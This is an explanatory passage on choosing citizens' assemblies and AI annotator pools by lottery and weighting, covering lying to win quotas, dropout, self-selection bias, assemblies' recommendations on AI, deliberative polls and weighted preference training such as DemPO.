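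Organisers usually have to trust what volunteers report about themselves, and quotas can reward a false answer. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with numbers based on a real assembly. People who are less concerned about climate change make up 20% of the public, so they get two seats on a panel of 10, but only four of the 100 volunteers belong to this group. The 96 more concerned volunteers compete for the other eight seats, so each has an 8% chance. If one of them claims to be less concerned, that person is one of five competing for two seats and has a 40% chance. If that person is selected, the less concerned group loses a seat.

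The researchers proved that a single lie can even guarantee a seat under LEXIMIN. In the earlier example, the 80 concerned country people had no chance because no unconcerned city people had volunteered. If one of the 80 pretends to be an unconcerned city person, a panel can include one of the other 79, but only alongside the liar. Those 79 have the lowest chances, so LEXIMIN first raises their chances as far as possible, which requires always choosing a panel with the liar on it.

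An organiser could instead make the highest chance as low as possible, which limits what anyone can gain by lying. But on eight of the nine datasets that Baharav and Flanigan studied, that method left some volunteers with no chance or almost none. Their own method, Goldilocks, tries to avoid both very high and very low chances by choosing the lottery that minimises this sum:

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

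The table shows what each method would do in the climate example after the lie.

| Method | The liar | Each of the other 79 concerned country people | Each of the remaining 20 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 100% | 1.3% | 40% |
| Uniform draw | 98% | 1.2% | 40% |
| Goldilocks | 89% | 1.1% | 41% |
| Lowest possible maximum | 45% | 0.6% | 45% |

None of the methods solves the problem here, because only the liar appears to have the missing combination of characteristics. The mathematical guarantees for Goldilocks assume that every combination in the pool has many members, and those for the uniform draw rest on similar assumptions.

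Real assemblies are usually less extreme. On seven of the nine datasets, Goldilocks came within 10% of the best possible value for both the lowest and the highest chance of selection. In one assembly, the highest chance was 3.5 times the minimum possible under LEXIMIN, compared with 1.4 times under Goldilocks.

Larger pools can also limit how much someone gains by lying. When the researchers simulated larger pools by duplicating the volunteers, the most a liar could gain fell under Goldilocks but stayed about the same under a close relative of LEXIMIN. Larger pools cost more, since a pool 10 times as large needs 10 times as many letters.

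Nobody has published a count of how often people lie. Organisers told Baharav and Flanigan that those who lie usually act alone, claim to belong to more marginalised groups and lie about characteristics that are hard to check. An address is much easier to verify than an opinion about the climate, and this is one consideration in choosing quotas.

### Members who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members withdraw or don't turn up. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) studied 22 Canadian and three American assemblies and found higher dropout rates among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education. The researchers suspect that these groups find it harder to cope with problems such as illness, lost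 childcare or a last-minute shift at work.

Even modest differences in dropout rates can leave quotas unfilled. Suppose a panel of 10 has five graduates, each with a 5% chance of dropping out, and five non-graduates, each with a 20% chance. All five graduates will turn up 77% of the time, but all five non-graduates only 33% of the time.

Organisers often choose alternates to replace panel members who leave. Some select a complete second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others choose a larger panel from the start, with extra people from groups whose members they expect to drop out. But these methods rely on guesswork or ignore the differences between groups, and every extra person costs money.

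Assos and colleagues propose using data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. Their software simulates many possible sets of dropouts and chooses the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. On real data, this method kept panels closer to their quotas than the usual methods did, and it needed fewer alternates.

In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) try to correct two weaknesses of the method. The method assumes that members drop out independently, but bad weather or a communication failure could keep many people away at once. It also does not account for fairness, and often makes some volunteers certain of selection. Gambhir and colleagues choose a panel that should stay balanced even if the estimated dropout rates are wrong by a margin the organiser sets. The organiser also sets a minimum and a maximum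 for every volunteer's chance of selection.

In their tests, overestimating the errors to protect against tended to do more harm than underestimating them. Narrowing the permitted range of chances also left panels further from their quotas after the dropouts.

### Which towns to invite from

Inviting people at random requires a list of them. Nordic countries have central population registers, so the draw is simple. Organisers in Britain and the United States use postal lists to reach random households. Gölz, Maly and colleagues (2025) note in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* that these lists under-represent rural areas, Hispanic households and households that don't speak English. In Germany each municipality keeps its own register, so organisers have to ask each one for access.

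The organisers of a German national assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters to people in no more than 80 municipalities, while giving every resident the same chance of an invitation. The usual solution in survey research is to choose municipalities with probability proportional to their population and send the same number of letters, here 250, to each. A municipality with twice as many residents is then twice as likely to be chosen, but if it is chosen, each resident is half as likely to get a letter, so the two effects cancel out.

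This fails for small towns. Many municipalities are reluctant to let organisers contact more than about 10% of their residents, so a town of 500 could receive only 50 letters. The smallest German municipality has nine inhabitants. Survey researchers can correct for this by giving some answers more weight, but an assembly can't give one person several seats.

Gölz and colleagues solve this problem by varying how often each municipality is drawn and how many letters it gets. A town of 500 people that can take only 50 letters has to be drawn five times as often as it would if it could take 250. Their simplest method sends small municipalities as many letters as they can take and divides the rest equally among the larger ones. Under mild conditions, it needs at most two more municipalities than the smallest number that could work.

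Past German draws relaxed the targets for the number of letters and towns. The new methods can meet both targets while giving residents equal chances, though everyone invited in a given draw will still come from a small number of towns.

### What quotas can't repair

Quotas can ensure that a panel has enough non-graduates, but not that those non-graduates think like the ones who declined. Suppose half of all non-graduates trust the government, and 3% of those accept an invitation, compared with 1% of the rest. Three-quarters of the non-graduates who accept will then trust the government. A panel with five seats for non-graduates will meet its quota, but on average nearly four of the five will trust the government, rather than the two or three that would match non-graduates as a whole.

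LEXIMIN, Goldilocks and the uniform draw can't correct this bias, because they treat volunteers with the same recorded characteristics alike. In this example, the correlation between trusting the government and accepting the invitation is only about 0.07, but by Meng's identity it shifts the result by 25 percentage points.

The best evidence on how volunteering varies with opinion comes from organisers who ask volunteers for their views. The climate example in *Manipulation-Robust Selection* was based on a real pool in which about 4% were less concerned about climate change, compared with 20% of the public. On those figures, less concerned people were about a sixth as likely to volunteer as everyone else. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap would remain among people of the same age, education and region. But the gap is too large to ignore, and an organiser who set quotas only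 on demographic characteristics could not have noticed it.

An organiser who knows about such a gap can set a quota on the opinion itself, as long as a reliable survey shows how common that opinion is among the public. Even then, the less concerned people who volunteer may differ from the less concerned people who don't, perhaps because the volunteers are more interested in politics or more confident in discussion.

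Researchers have tried to estimate or correct the remaining bias indirectly. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* aims to give everyone in the public, not only volunteers, an equal chance of selection by adjusting for how likely different people are to accept an invitation. This adjustment can use only what the organiser knows about people, so it can't correct for differences between people whose known characteristics are the same.

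*Maximally Random Sortition* provides another partial check with an experiment that removed one set of quotas at a time. The experiment measures how well a panel matches the public on a characteristic the organiser didn't balance, but only for characteristics that volunteers reported. Neither approach compares people who accepted with people who declined within the same group. That would require answers from the decliners, for example through a short questionnaire sent with the invitation, and many people who ignore the invitation would probably ignore the questionnaire too.

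The same limit applies when developers use these methods to choose whose feedback trains a model, as Sana and colleagues did with PRISM's participants. Their draw could balance the participants' recorded characteristics, but not whatever led them to sign up for paid online tasks.

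## What have citizens' assemblies decided about AI and other technologies?

After being chosen by lottery, the members of a citizens' assembly usually spend several days questioning experts, talking in small groups with a facilitator, and drafting and voting on recommendations. The recommendations go to the government, parliament or other body that convened the assembly, and that body can usually reject them.

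EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland worked in November 2025. The centre belongs to EPFL, a federal university of technology in Lausanne. On the first day, the 40 members agreed on rules for their discussions, heard a professor from the centre explain AI, and talked to two members of the Swiss parliament. On the second day, they questioned more experts and grouped their concerns into eight clusters. On the third day, they cut these to five and set objectives for each. On the last day, they wrote proposals, voted where they disagreed, and watched on a large screen as staff edited the final wording.

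### From recommendation to law

Ireland's assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion influenced the law more than most, partly because Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum. The assemblies started the process, and the government then put both questions to the voters, who approved the changes in 2015 and 2018.

France's climate assembly, which met after the yellow-vest protests, did not end in a referendum. Internazionale, an Italian news magazine, reports that lobbyists and politicians significantly changed its proposals, which left many members feeling shut out. Still, 73% of members said assemblies can improve democratic life, and 5% disagreed. More than ten members later ran for office.

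The Brussels region has made assemblies a regular part of its parliament's work. Residents can ask for one if they collect 1,000 signatures, and a petition about the city's rubbish led to an assembly in the spring of 2026. Forty-five residents sat with 15 members of parliament, and the parliament had to examine the proposals and report back. Politicians who helped write a proposal may be more willing to adopt it, but they also have more chance to weaken it before a vote.

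### What the technology assemblies recommended

At least five assemblies have dealt with AI or a related technology since 2023. The European Commission convened two of them, one on virtual worlds (immersive 3D environments sometimes called the metaverse) and one on democracy that also covered AI.

| Assembly | Members | Length | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU panel on virtual worlds (2023) | About 150 | Three weekends | What should guide the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds | 23 recommendations |
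| Belgian panel on AI (2024) | 60 | Three weekends | How AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and priorities for the next five years | 9 key messages |
| Swiss assembly on AI (2025) | 40 | Two weekends | What society and politicians should do about AI | 20 proposals |
| Snohomish County assembly on AI, United States (2026) | 29 | Three weekends | How the county government should use AI | 35 recommendations |
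| EU panel on democratic resilience | About 150 | Three sessions over three months | How to strengthen democratic life and public participation | 23 recommendations |

The three assemblies devoted to AI all wanted people to keep control of important decisions. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) reports that the Belgian panel wanted AI to help workers without replacing them and humans to stay involved in its decisions. The Swiss members opposed letting AI make decisions for them. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that members in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked that humans always make the final decision, that staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and that residents have legal recourse if their data leaks. They also proposed an oversight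 board of independent experts, residents and county employees.

The assemblies differed in how specific they were. The Belgian organisers asked for a vision instead of recommendations, because they expected technical details to go out of date quickly. The Swiss members proposed a new federal office for AI, a levy on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance.

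An assembly can work out details that a survey would struggle to cover. The Swiss organisers surveyed 734 people beforehand, and 90% agreed that an AI system should tell users they are dealing with a machine. The assembly then proposed a national label for work made by humans, backed by a tamper-proof digital signature. Few survey respondents would have an opinion on the maximum error rate for a county's AI systems, but one group in Snohomish suggested that the county should stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others argued for a limit closer to 5%.

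The voting rule also affects what an assembly appears to think. In Snohomish, a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. A recommendation that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace an entire department or type of job received 79%. If all 29 members voted, that is 23 votes, one short of passing. Several dozen recommendations received between 50% and 80%, enough to pass under simple majority voting, and the final report lists them separately as having "broad support".

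### Who accepted the invitation

The Belgian organisers sent 16,200 invitations and received 1,170 replies, or 7.2%. The Brussels rubbish assembly received 760 replies to 10,000 invitations, or 7.6%. Both rates are above the 2% to 5% that organisers usually report. In Switzerland, organisers sent 7,000 letters and found 177 people who were willing and available for all four days, or 2.5%.

The Swiss organisers sent a questionnaire with the invitation, so they could measure part of the drop-off between invitation and panel. Of the 734 people who answered it, about a quarter volunteered for the assembly. The organisers then chose members by weighted lottery to match targets for age, sex, education and politics.

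| | Answered the questionnaire | Volunteered | Became members |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud, where EPFL is | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| On the right of the political scale (8 to 10 out of 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

On these figures, about 15% of people on the right volunteered, compared with about 25% of everyone else who gave their politics. The lottery made up some of the difference, though 8.1% of the members who answered the question is only three people. The comparison is also limited because nine in ten people who got the letter did not fill in the questionnaire. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some people who felt unfamiliar with AI. If so, the missing people are probably those whose opinions about AI differ most from the volunteers'.

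The Belgian organisers aimed to give 34% of the seats to people aged 16 to 24, well above that group's share of the population, and ended up with 23 such members out of 60. Only two members had no more than a primary education, about half the number the organisers wanted. To keep the people they had recruited, the organisers paid members €320, arranged childcare, offered hotel rooms to those who lived far away and phoned everyone beforehand. All 60 came to the first session and only three dropped out later.

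Snohomish paid members $500 and provided childcare. KNKX reports 29 members, while the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 residents began the work. If both figures are right, more than a quarter left, and the panel may have become less balanced.

### Who set the question and chose the experts

In most of these cases, the body that wanted advice also chose the subject. FPS Foreign Affairs, Belgium's foreign ministry, chose AI for its panel and organised the panel itself. In Brussels, however, the residents who signed the petition chose the subject.

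For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), Petit and Oleart attended every session of the Belgian panel and the EU panel on virtual worlds. They argue that both panels were "citizenwashing", meaning that organisers used the public's participation to make existing policy look legitimate. In support, they claim that the questions assumed the technology would go ahead, that the experts were mostly sympathetic to it, and that the recommendations largely agreed with what the EU was already doing.

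The wording of the questions supports the first claim. The Commission asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", so a member who thought the EU should not spend money on them had to answer a question that presupposed their development. The Belgian panel could discuss risks, but its questions also presupposed that AI would be developed further.

Petit and Oleart have stronger evidence about the experts. The virtual worlds panel watched a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without hearing a critical view alongside it. When members put questions to the experts, a theatre group gave comic answers alongside the real ones. On the last weekend, a member still had to ask what the metaverse was. In Belgium, more than 40 experts took part, but trade unions and digital rights campaign groups were absent. Organisers told Petit and Oleart that they had changed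 the experts for the final session because members had been so critical of AI earlier.

The claim about the recommendations is weaker. Petit and Oleart count only one recommendation on virtual worlds that mentions binding legislation. But in another published recommendation, members asked the EU to adjust its labour laws and shut out providers from countries that don't respect them, and in a third they called for new regulations to make companies adopt a standard consent system. In Belgium, Petit and Oleart found little beyond calls for investment, low taxes and partnerships with business. But the Belgian panel also suggested a tax on robots in its report, and warned that a few companies' control of AI could endanger democracy. Members seem to have been more willing to challenge policy than Petit and Oleart suggest, although the organisers made it harder.

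The Swiss assembly had a different problem, because a university AI centre organised and partly funded it, and one of the centre's professors introduced the subject. The members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research and gave EPFL as an example of who should receive it. The centre didn't necessarily steer them, since universities were already the most trusted developers of AI in the survey before the assembly, with 57% expressing high trust in them, compared with 10% for technology companies. But the centre's influence would have been easier to rule out if another organisation had chosen the experts.

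In Snohomish, the county council supported the assembly after journalists reported on local officials' use of ChatGPT. Some members wanted to spend more time on the environmental effects of data centres, but facilitators kept bringing them back to what the county controlled. A few members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to publish them as an appendix. The county executive kept its staff away from the assembly to protect its independence. Several members disliked this because they were writing rules for people they couldn't question.

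Organisers have to narrow the subject, since an assembly can't discuss everything about AI in three weekends. They can let members choose the issues within that subject, as the Swiss assembly did, or publish what members say about other topics, as Snohomish did. Neither measure corrects a biased choice of experts, because members don't know what the missing experts would have told them.

### Deliberative polls

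A deliberative poll asks a sample of people the same questions before and after they learn about and discuss an issue. Participants don't need to agree on recommendations. The results show how many participants hold each opinion and how those numbers changed.

Meta has used deliberative polls for its Community Forums. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes the second forum, in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how AI chatbots should develop and interact with people. They discussed 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against, in small groups on video calls. According to Stanford (2024), software moderated the calls by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had not spoken, and intervening when someone was rude. It also helped each group write questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another.

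This design avoids some of the weaknesses of the European panels. Participants read the case against each proposal, and the software applied the same rules to every group. The sample also averaged about 386 people per country, which was enough to compare countries. Even a perfect random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 5 points, so the poll could detect large shifts in one country but not small ones.

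Meta still decided to hold the forum on its own technology, and it could do what it liked with the results. Rose, who used to work on the programme at Meta, says in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that it has grown into a consortium of several companies. This is evidence that the forums changed how companies consult the public, but not that they changed any of Meta's products, and Rose's account gives no example of such a change. OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec was smaller and included no deliberation, but OpenAI published a list of the changes it made and the requests it refused, so outsiders can judge its response.

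In October 2025, Stanford ran a deliberative poll on Colorado's law on AI systems that help make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part. The researchers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people.

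A control group answers the same questions without joining the deliberation. If a news story changes everybody's opinion of AI, the control group's answers change too, and researchers can subtract that change. But the Colorado groups are small, so the margin of error for comparing the two groups' final answers would be about 18 points there, compared with about 9 for the national samples, even if all four groups were random samples. Researchers can detect smaller effects by following the same people over time, as long as people's answers don't vary much for other reasons.

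According to Rose, Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law. He cites this as an example of legislators struggling to keep up with technology, and does not link the change to the poll.

### Did deliberation change people's minds?

The Belgian panel provides the most detailed figures. Members answered the same questions at the start and end, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree, or no trust) to 5 (completely agree, or complete trust).

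| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Worry about the development of AI | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Belief that AI threatens employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Trust in politics in general | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Belief that people chosen by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Members became much more favourable to AI. Trust rose from 2.6 to 3.8, an increase of 46%, though the panel's report gives it as 26%. A change this large among about 60 people is unlikely to be chance, but its cause is harder to determine because the panel had no control group. Members spent part of the first weekend trying out 15 AI applications, which may have made the technology seem less threatening. The organisers' change of experts for the last session could also have had an effect, especially because they made it to balance the members' negative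 views.

By the end, members mostly rejected the idea that AI threatens jobs, yet the text they approved that same weekend warns of lost pay, rising unemployment and harm to many professions. Perhaps they had come to think that governments could prevent these harms, or the two measures may have captured different things. An organiser would have reached opposite conclusions about whether members were worried about jobs depending on whether they had only the scores or only the text.

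In a survey at the end of the Swiss assembly, 39 members also reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant change. They rated the EPFL team's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. That is good evidence that they felt fairly treated, but it can't show that the information was balanced.

KNKX reports that members' views in Snohomish shifted in both directions. A software engineer who used AI every day said he had begun to think more about its social effects. A member who had hoped to stop the county using AI altogether came to see its value for services such as translation. Interviews with a few members can't show which way the whole group moved, but they suggest that an average could hide a good deal of change, because opposing shifts can cancel out.

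The Belgian figures offer little support for Rose's argument that involving the public can rebuild trust in governments. Members gained confidence in citizens' panels, but their trust in the federal government rose by only 0.1 and their trust in the European institutions fell by the same amount. Trust was measured before anyone knew how politicians would respond to the recommendations. It could fall if politicians ignore them, as some members of the French climate assembly felt had happened there.

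### An AI system as mediator

Assemblies are small partly because every discussion group needs a facilitator. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* considers whether a language model could ease the conflict between including many people, giving them an equal say and letting them discuss an issue properly. It draws on an experiment by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2024.

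In the experiment, small groups of people in the UK considered political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. Each person wrote an opinion. The system, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, used these opinions to draft several statements that the whole group might support. It predicted how each member would rank the drafts and chose the one that ranked highest overall. Members then criticised this statement, and the system revised it.

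Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% that would mean no preference. The process also brought their opinions closer together, with more people supporting the majority's position at the end than at the beginning. Opinions did not converge in this way when people exchanged views without a mediator. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly demographically matched to the UK population, and the system again helped people find common ground.

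The matched group makes it more likely that the results hold for the British public, and not only for people who sign up for online studies. But earlier participants still influence the Habermas Machine, which learned from their ratings what kinds of statement people approve of, much as a reward model learns from annotators. If those participants came from a narrow group, the system could be worse at predicting what other people would accept. It would then tend to choose statements that suited some members of an assembly better than others, even if the assembly were perfectly balanced.

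Convergence could mean that people had understood one another better, or that those in the minority had given in to a well-written summary of the majority view. The researchers found that the statements did take account of minority criticism, which makes the second explanation less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

In a simpler use of AI, the Belgian panel's organisers recorded some of the discussions, transcribed them automatically and had a language model, GPT-4, summarise them. Recordings from a single laptop in the middle of the table were too unreliable, but those from individual microphones worked well. Petit and Oleart describe the transcription as unsuccessful, perhaps because the groups they watched used a laptop. An assembly that relied on such summaries would lose contributions from members whom the microphone picked up badly, such as those with soft voices or strong dialects.

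### How many recommendations took effect?

The best evidence on adoption comes from the EU panel on virtual worlds, because the Commission matched its actions to the panel's numbered recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023), published less than three months after the panel ended, says that the Commission's new strategy addresses five of the 23 recommendations and that a sixth, on digital identity, was already under development elsewhere.

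The European Commission's later *Laying the Groundwork for Concrete Action* says that the recommendations "directly inspired" its strategy, and links seven of them to particular projects. Two of the seven were also on the earlier list of six, so the two lists together cover 11 recommendations, slightly under half of the total.

However, some of the actions the Commission cites only loosely match the recommendations. The panel recommended an international police body with specialist officers for virtual worlds, and the Commission cites an observatory at Europol, the EU's police agency, that tracks risks and opportunities for law enforcement. The panel also wanted new regulations requiring companies to use a standard system for consent to data collection, and the Commission cites a project that is writing guidance and a code of conduct. Counting only the recommendations that the Commission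 had carried out as written would give a figure well below 11.

Even a full match between a recommendation and the Commission's policy doesn't prove that the panel made a difference. The Commission acknowledges that some recommendations reflected work it was already doing. It had launched an industry coalition on virtual reality five months before the panel first met, and the panel later asked for companies, researchers and the EU to work together. The five recommendations it took up first concerned funding, collaboration, teacher training, health and Europe's global position, all of which fit easily with its existing work. Evidence of influence would be a recommendation that the Commission adopted but had not already planned. Petit and Oleart found that the strategy cited the panel mainly where this supported the Commission's own arguments.

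It is too early, or too difficult, to calculate an adoption rate for the other assemblies. The Belgian panel was meant to inspire the EU's priorities for 2024 to 2029, which EU leaders adopted two months after it ended. A message such as "help people without replacing them" is so broad that almost any policy on jobs could count as adopting it. Press Club Brussels reports that the panel's concerns about deepfakes and the environment went beyond what EU policy covered. No government had commissioned the Swiss assembly, so none had to reply to it. EPFL describes its proposals as a basis for further political and academic work.

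The Snohomish recommendations have a more direct route into law. Two councillors had sponsored the resolution supporting the assembly, and council members told KNKX they would consider adopting its recommendations into law. Jared Mead, one of the sponsors, expected some ideas to be impossible to implement and others to be ideas the council could never have thought of. The assembly's members planned to present their report to the council on 8 July 2026.

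The EU panel on democratic resilience has received only a general reply so far. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission said the recommendations would inform its work and build on a programme it presented in November 2025. Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said they reinforced its existing commitment to strengthening trust in democracy and making online spaces safer.

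## Can weighting correct a skewed pool?

An assembly's organisers can keep sending letters until enough people accept, but a developer that has already paid for thousands of comparisons usually has to work with the annotators it has. It can still give some annotators more weight than others, as pollsters do when too few young people answer. Weighting can correct for differences between groups if the developer knows who belongs to which group and how large each group is in the target population, but it can't correct for differences within a group between people who took part and people who didn't.

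### Post-stratification

Suppose 1,000 annotators say whether they approve of a chatbot's answer to a medical question. Group A makes up 80% of the pool and group B 20%, but each makes up half of the target population. If 70% of A and 40% of B approve, the raw approval rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40%, or 64%.

Post-stratification amounts to giving each person a weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the pool

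Each member of A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each member of B gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The 800 members of A now count as 500 people, and so do the 200 members of B. The weighted approval rate is 55%, as it would be in a pool split evenly between the groups.

The cost is precision, because half of the result now depends on 200 people. Survey statisticians estimate the loss by calculating an effective sample size:

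effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,562.5, so the 1,000 annotators are worth about 640. The margin of error rises from 3.1 points to 3.9. The loss grows quickly as B becomes scarcer in the pool:

| Members of B among 1,000 annotators | Weight of each member of B | Effective sample size | Margin, in percentage points either way |
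|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 640 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 5 | 360 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 10 | 190 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 15.6 |

Analysts often cap large weights to limit this loss. If the pool had 50 members of B and the analyst capped their weight at 5, the effective sample size would rise from 190 to about 370. But B would make up only a third of the total weight, and the estimate would be 60% instead of 55%.

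The weighted figure of 55% is right only if the volunteers in each group think like the members who didn't volunteer. If people in B who didn't volunteer approve at a rate of only 20%, the true approval rate is about 45%, because volunteers are a tiny part of the population. Weighting has then removed 9 of the 19 points of error, but it still shows a majority in favour when a majority is against. The true rate also falls outside the 3.9-point margin of error, which allows only for chance. Meng's identity allows for bias as well, and by that measure these 1,000 answers are about as accurate as answers from 25 people chosen at random.

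Weighting can also make an estimate worse. If 60% of the non-volunteers in B approved, the true figure would be 65%, and the raw 64% would be almost right by accident because two errors nearly cancel. The pool has too few members of B, which pushes the raw figure up, and the members of B who joined are unusually critical, which pushes it down. Weighting removes only the first error and leaves the estimate 10 points too low. An organiser who has only the volunteers' answers can't tell which of these cases applies.

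### Several characteristics at once

Post-stratification becomes harder when a developer wants to correct for many characteristics. Seven characteristics with four categories each make 16,384 combinations, so a pool of 1,000 people would leave nearly all of them empty, and an empty group can't receive a weight.

Raking avoids the problem by adjusting for one characteristic at a time. Suppose a pool of 100 people has 40 male graduates, 20 male non-graduates, 30 female graduates and 10 female non-graduates. Half the public are men, half are women, and 40% have a degree. The analyst first weights the pool to match the public on gender, then on education. The second step slightly disturbs the match on gender, so the analyst repeats both steps until the changes are negligible.

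| Step | Men | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted pool | 60% | 70% |
| Weight on gender | 50% | 70.8% |
| Weight on education | 53.1% | 40% |
| Weight on gender again | 50% | 40.3% |
| Weight on education again | 50.03% | 40% |

Raking needs only the population's share of each category, such as the proportions of women and graduates. Like quotas, it can match all of these shares and still give a combination of characteristics the wrong weight. In the example, female non-graduates make up 27.6% of the weighted pool. If they were really 35% of the public, the totals for gender and education would still be right, so checking those totals would not reveal the error.

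Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, keeps the combinations but deals with the thin data in each. The analyst first fits a statistical model that predicts a person's answer from their characteristics. The model then supplies a prediction for every combination, including those with few or no respondents, and the analyst averages the predictions according to how many people in the population have each combination:

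estimate = sum of (people in the combination × predicted answer) / total population

According to *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), this lets analysts use more characteristics, and more interactions between them, than standard weighting allows.

The "multilevel" part of the method pulls the estimate for a small group towards the average of similar groups. A simplified version of the calculation is:

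smoothed estimate = (n × group's average + k × average of similar groups) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of respondents in the group, and k is larger when groups of this kind usually resemble one another. Suppose k is 12 and similar groups have an average approval rate of 50%. If all three respondents in a group approve, the group's estimate is 60% instead of 100%. If 80% of a group's 300 respondents approve, its estimate is 78.8%, because 300 answers largely outweigh the average of similar groups.

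MRP needs a count of the people with each combination of characteristics, and a census may not provide this for traits like religion or political party. Like simpler weighting, MRP also assumes that people who volunteered resemble others with the same characteristics. In the earlier example, a good model of the volunteers in B would still predict 40% approval.

### Putting weights into training

A pollster weights answers to a question that every respondent has answered. A preference dataset may contain tens of thousands of different comparisons, many judged by only one person each, so there is no single percentage to correct and the developer has to apply the weights during training.

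Training adjusts a model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the response the annotator chose. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives that response a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if it gives it 90%. In standard training, the developer minimises the average loss over all comparisons. In weighted training, the average becomes:

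weighted loss = sum of (w/N × loss) / sum of (w/N)

For each comparison, w is the annotator's weight and N is the number of comparisons the annotator made. Dividing by N counts each person once, and w corrects the balance between groups.

If all 1,000 people in the earlier example had compared the same two responses, and "approve" meant preferring the first, an unweighted reward model would learn a gap of ln(0.64/0.36), or 0.58, in favour of the first response. Weighting would reduce the gap to 0.20. If the true approval rate were 45%, the correct gap would be −0.20, so training would still push the model in the wrong direction, though less strongly than without weighting.

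Developers can weight each comparison's loss in the same way in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the reward model. Liu and colleagues explain that DPO instead calculates the gap in reward between two responses from the language model's own probabilities. It finds how much training has changed each response's log-probability from that of a frozen reference model, then multiplies the difference between the two changes by a constant.

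Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, propose copying data as a simpler way to get almost the same effect. Multiplying the weights 0.625 and 2.5 by 1.6 gives 1 and 4, so the developer would keep each judgement from A and add three copies of each judgement from B. Copying requires no change to the training software, but it is less exact because the weights are rounded to whole numbers.

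They tested the method in a simulation with 3,000 tweets, each labeled 12 times as offensive or not. They assumed that half the population is quicker to call a tweet offensive and half is slower, with each type differing from the average by 5 to 30 percentage points. They then removed half of the quicker type's labels, leaving each tweet with three labels from that type and six from the slower type, and duplicated the three. Copying restores the balance but adds no information, so the resulting 12 labels are equivalent to eight by the formula for effective sample size.

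A classifier trained on the skewed labels gave worse estimates of the share of people who would find a tweet offensive, and the errors grew as the two types disagreed more. Copying the underrepresented type's labels brought the errors down to about the level of a classifier trained on balanced labels. But all the classifiers were about equally good at the yes-or-no decision. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a skewed pool reverses a verdict only when opinion is closely divided. A reward model is more vulnerable to a skewed pool than a yes-or-no classifier, because the size of the gap between two scores affects how far training moves the model being trained with those scores.

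For hate speech, which was much rarer in the labels, copying helped on the tweets where annotators were closely split but not on the full set. The simulation also gave the method ideal conditions, since annotators differed only by group and the researchers knew everyone's group. Eckman and colleagues point out that weights reduce bias only if they are based on characteristics related to the judgements, and that real annotators sometimes report their characteristics inaccurately.

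Some reward models already weight annotators by their estimated reliability. In models that Liu and colleagues review, each annotator has a reliability score, β, which multiplies the gap between the reward scores of two responses. When the gap is 1, the predicted chance that an annotator chooses the higher-scoring response is 73% if β is 1 and 62% if β is 0.5. β reflects how closely a person's choices follow a ranking that everyone is assumed to share, so members of a small group with its own views could look unreliable. Reliability scores could therefore reduce the influence that a developer had given such a group through demographic weights.

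### Democratic Preference Optimization

In February 2026 Sana and colleagues published the most direct test so far of whether correcting the pool changes a language model. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), applies the lottery used for citizens' assemblies to the people whose preferences train the model. They used PRISM, which links each rating to the rater's profile, and took US adults as the target population.

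Removing people who had answered PRISM's survey but given no ratings left 1,394 annotators and 57,750 comparisons. The quotas limited the panel to 145 members and covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Answers such as "other" and "prefer not to say" had no quota. LEXIMIN, which makes any annotator's lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then produced a lottery over panels that met the quotas.

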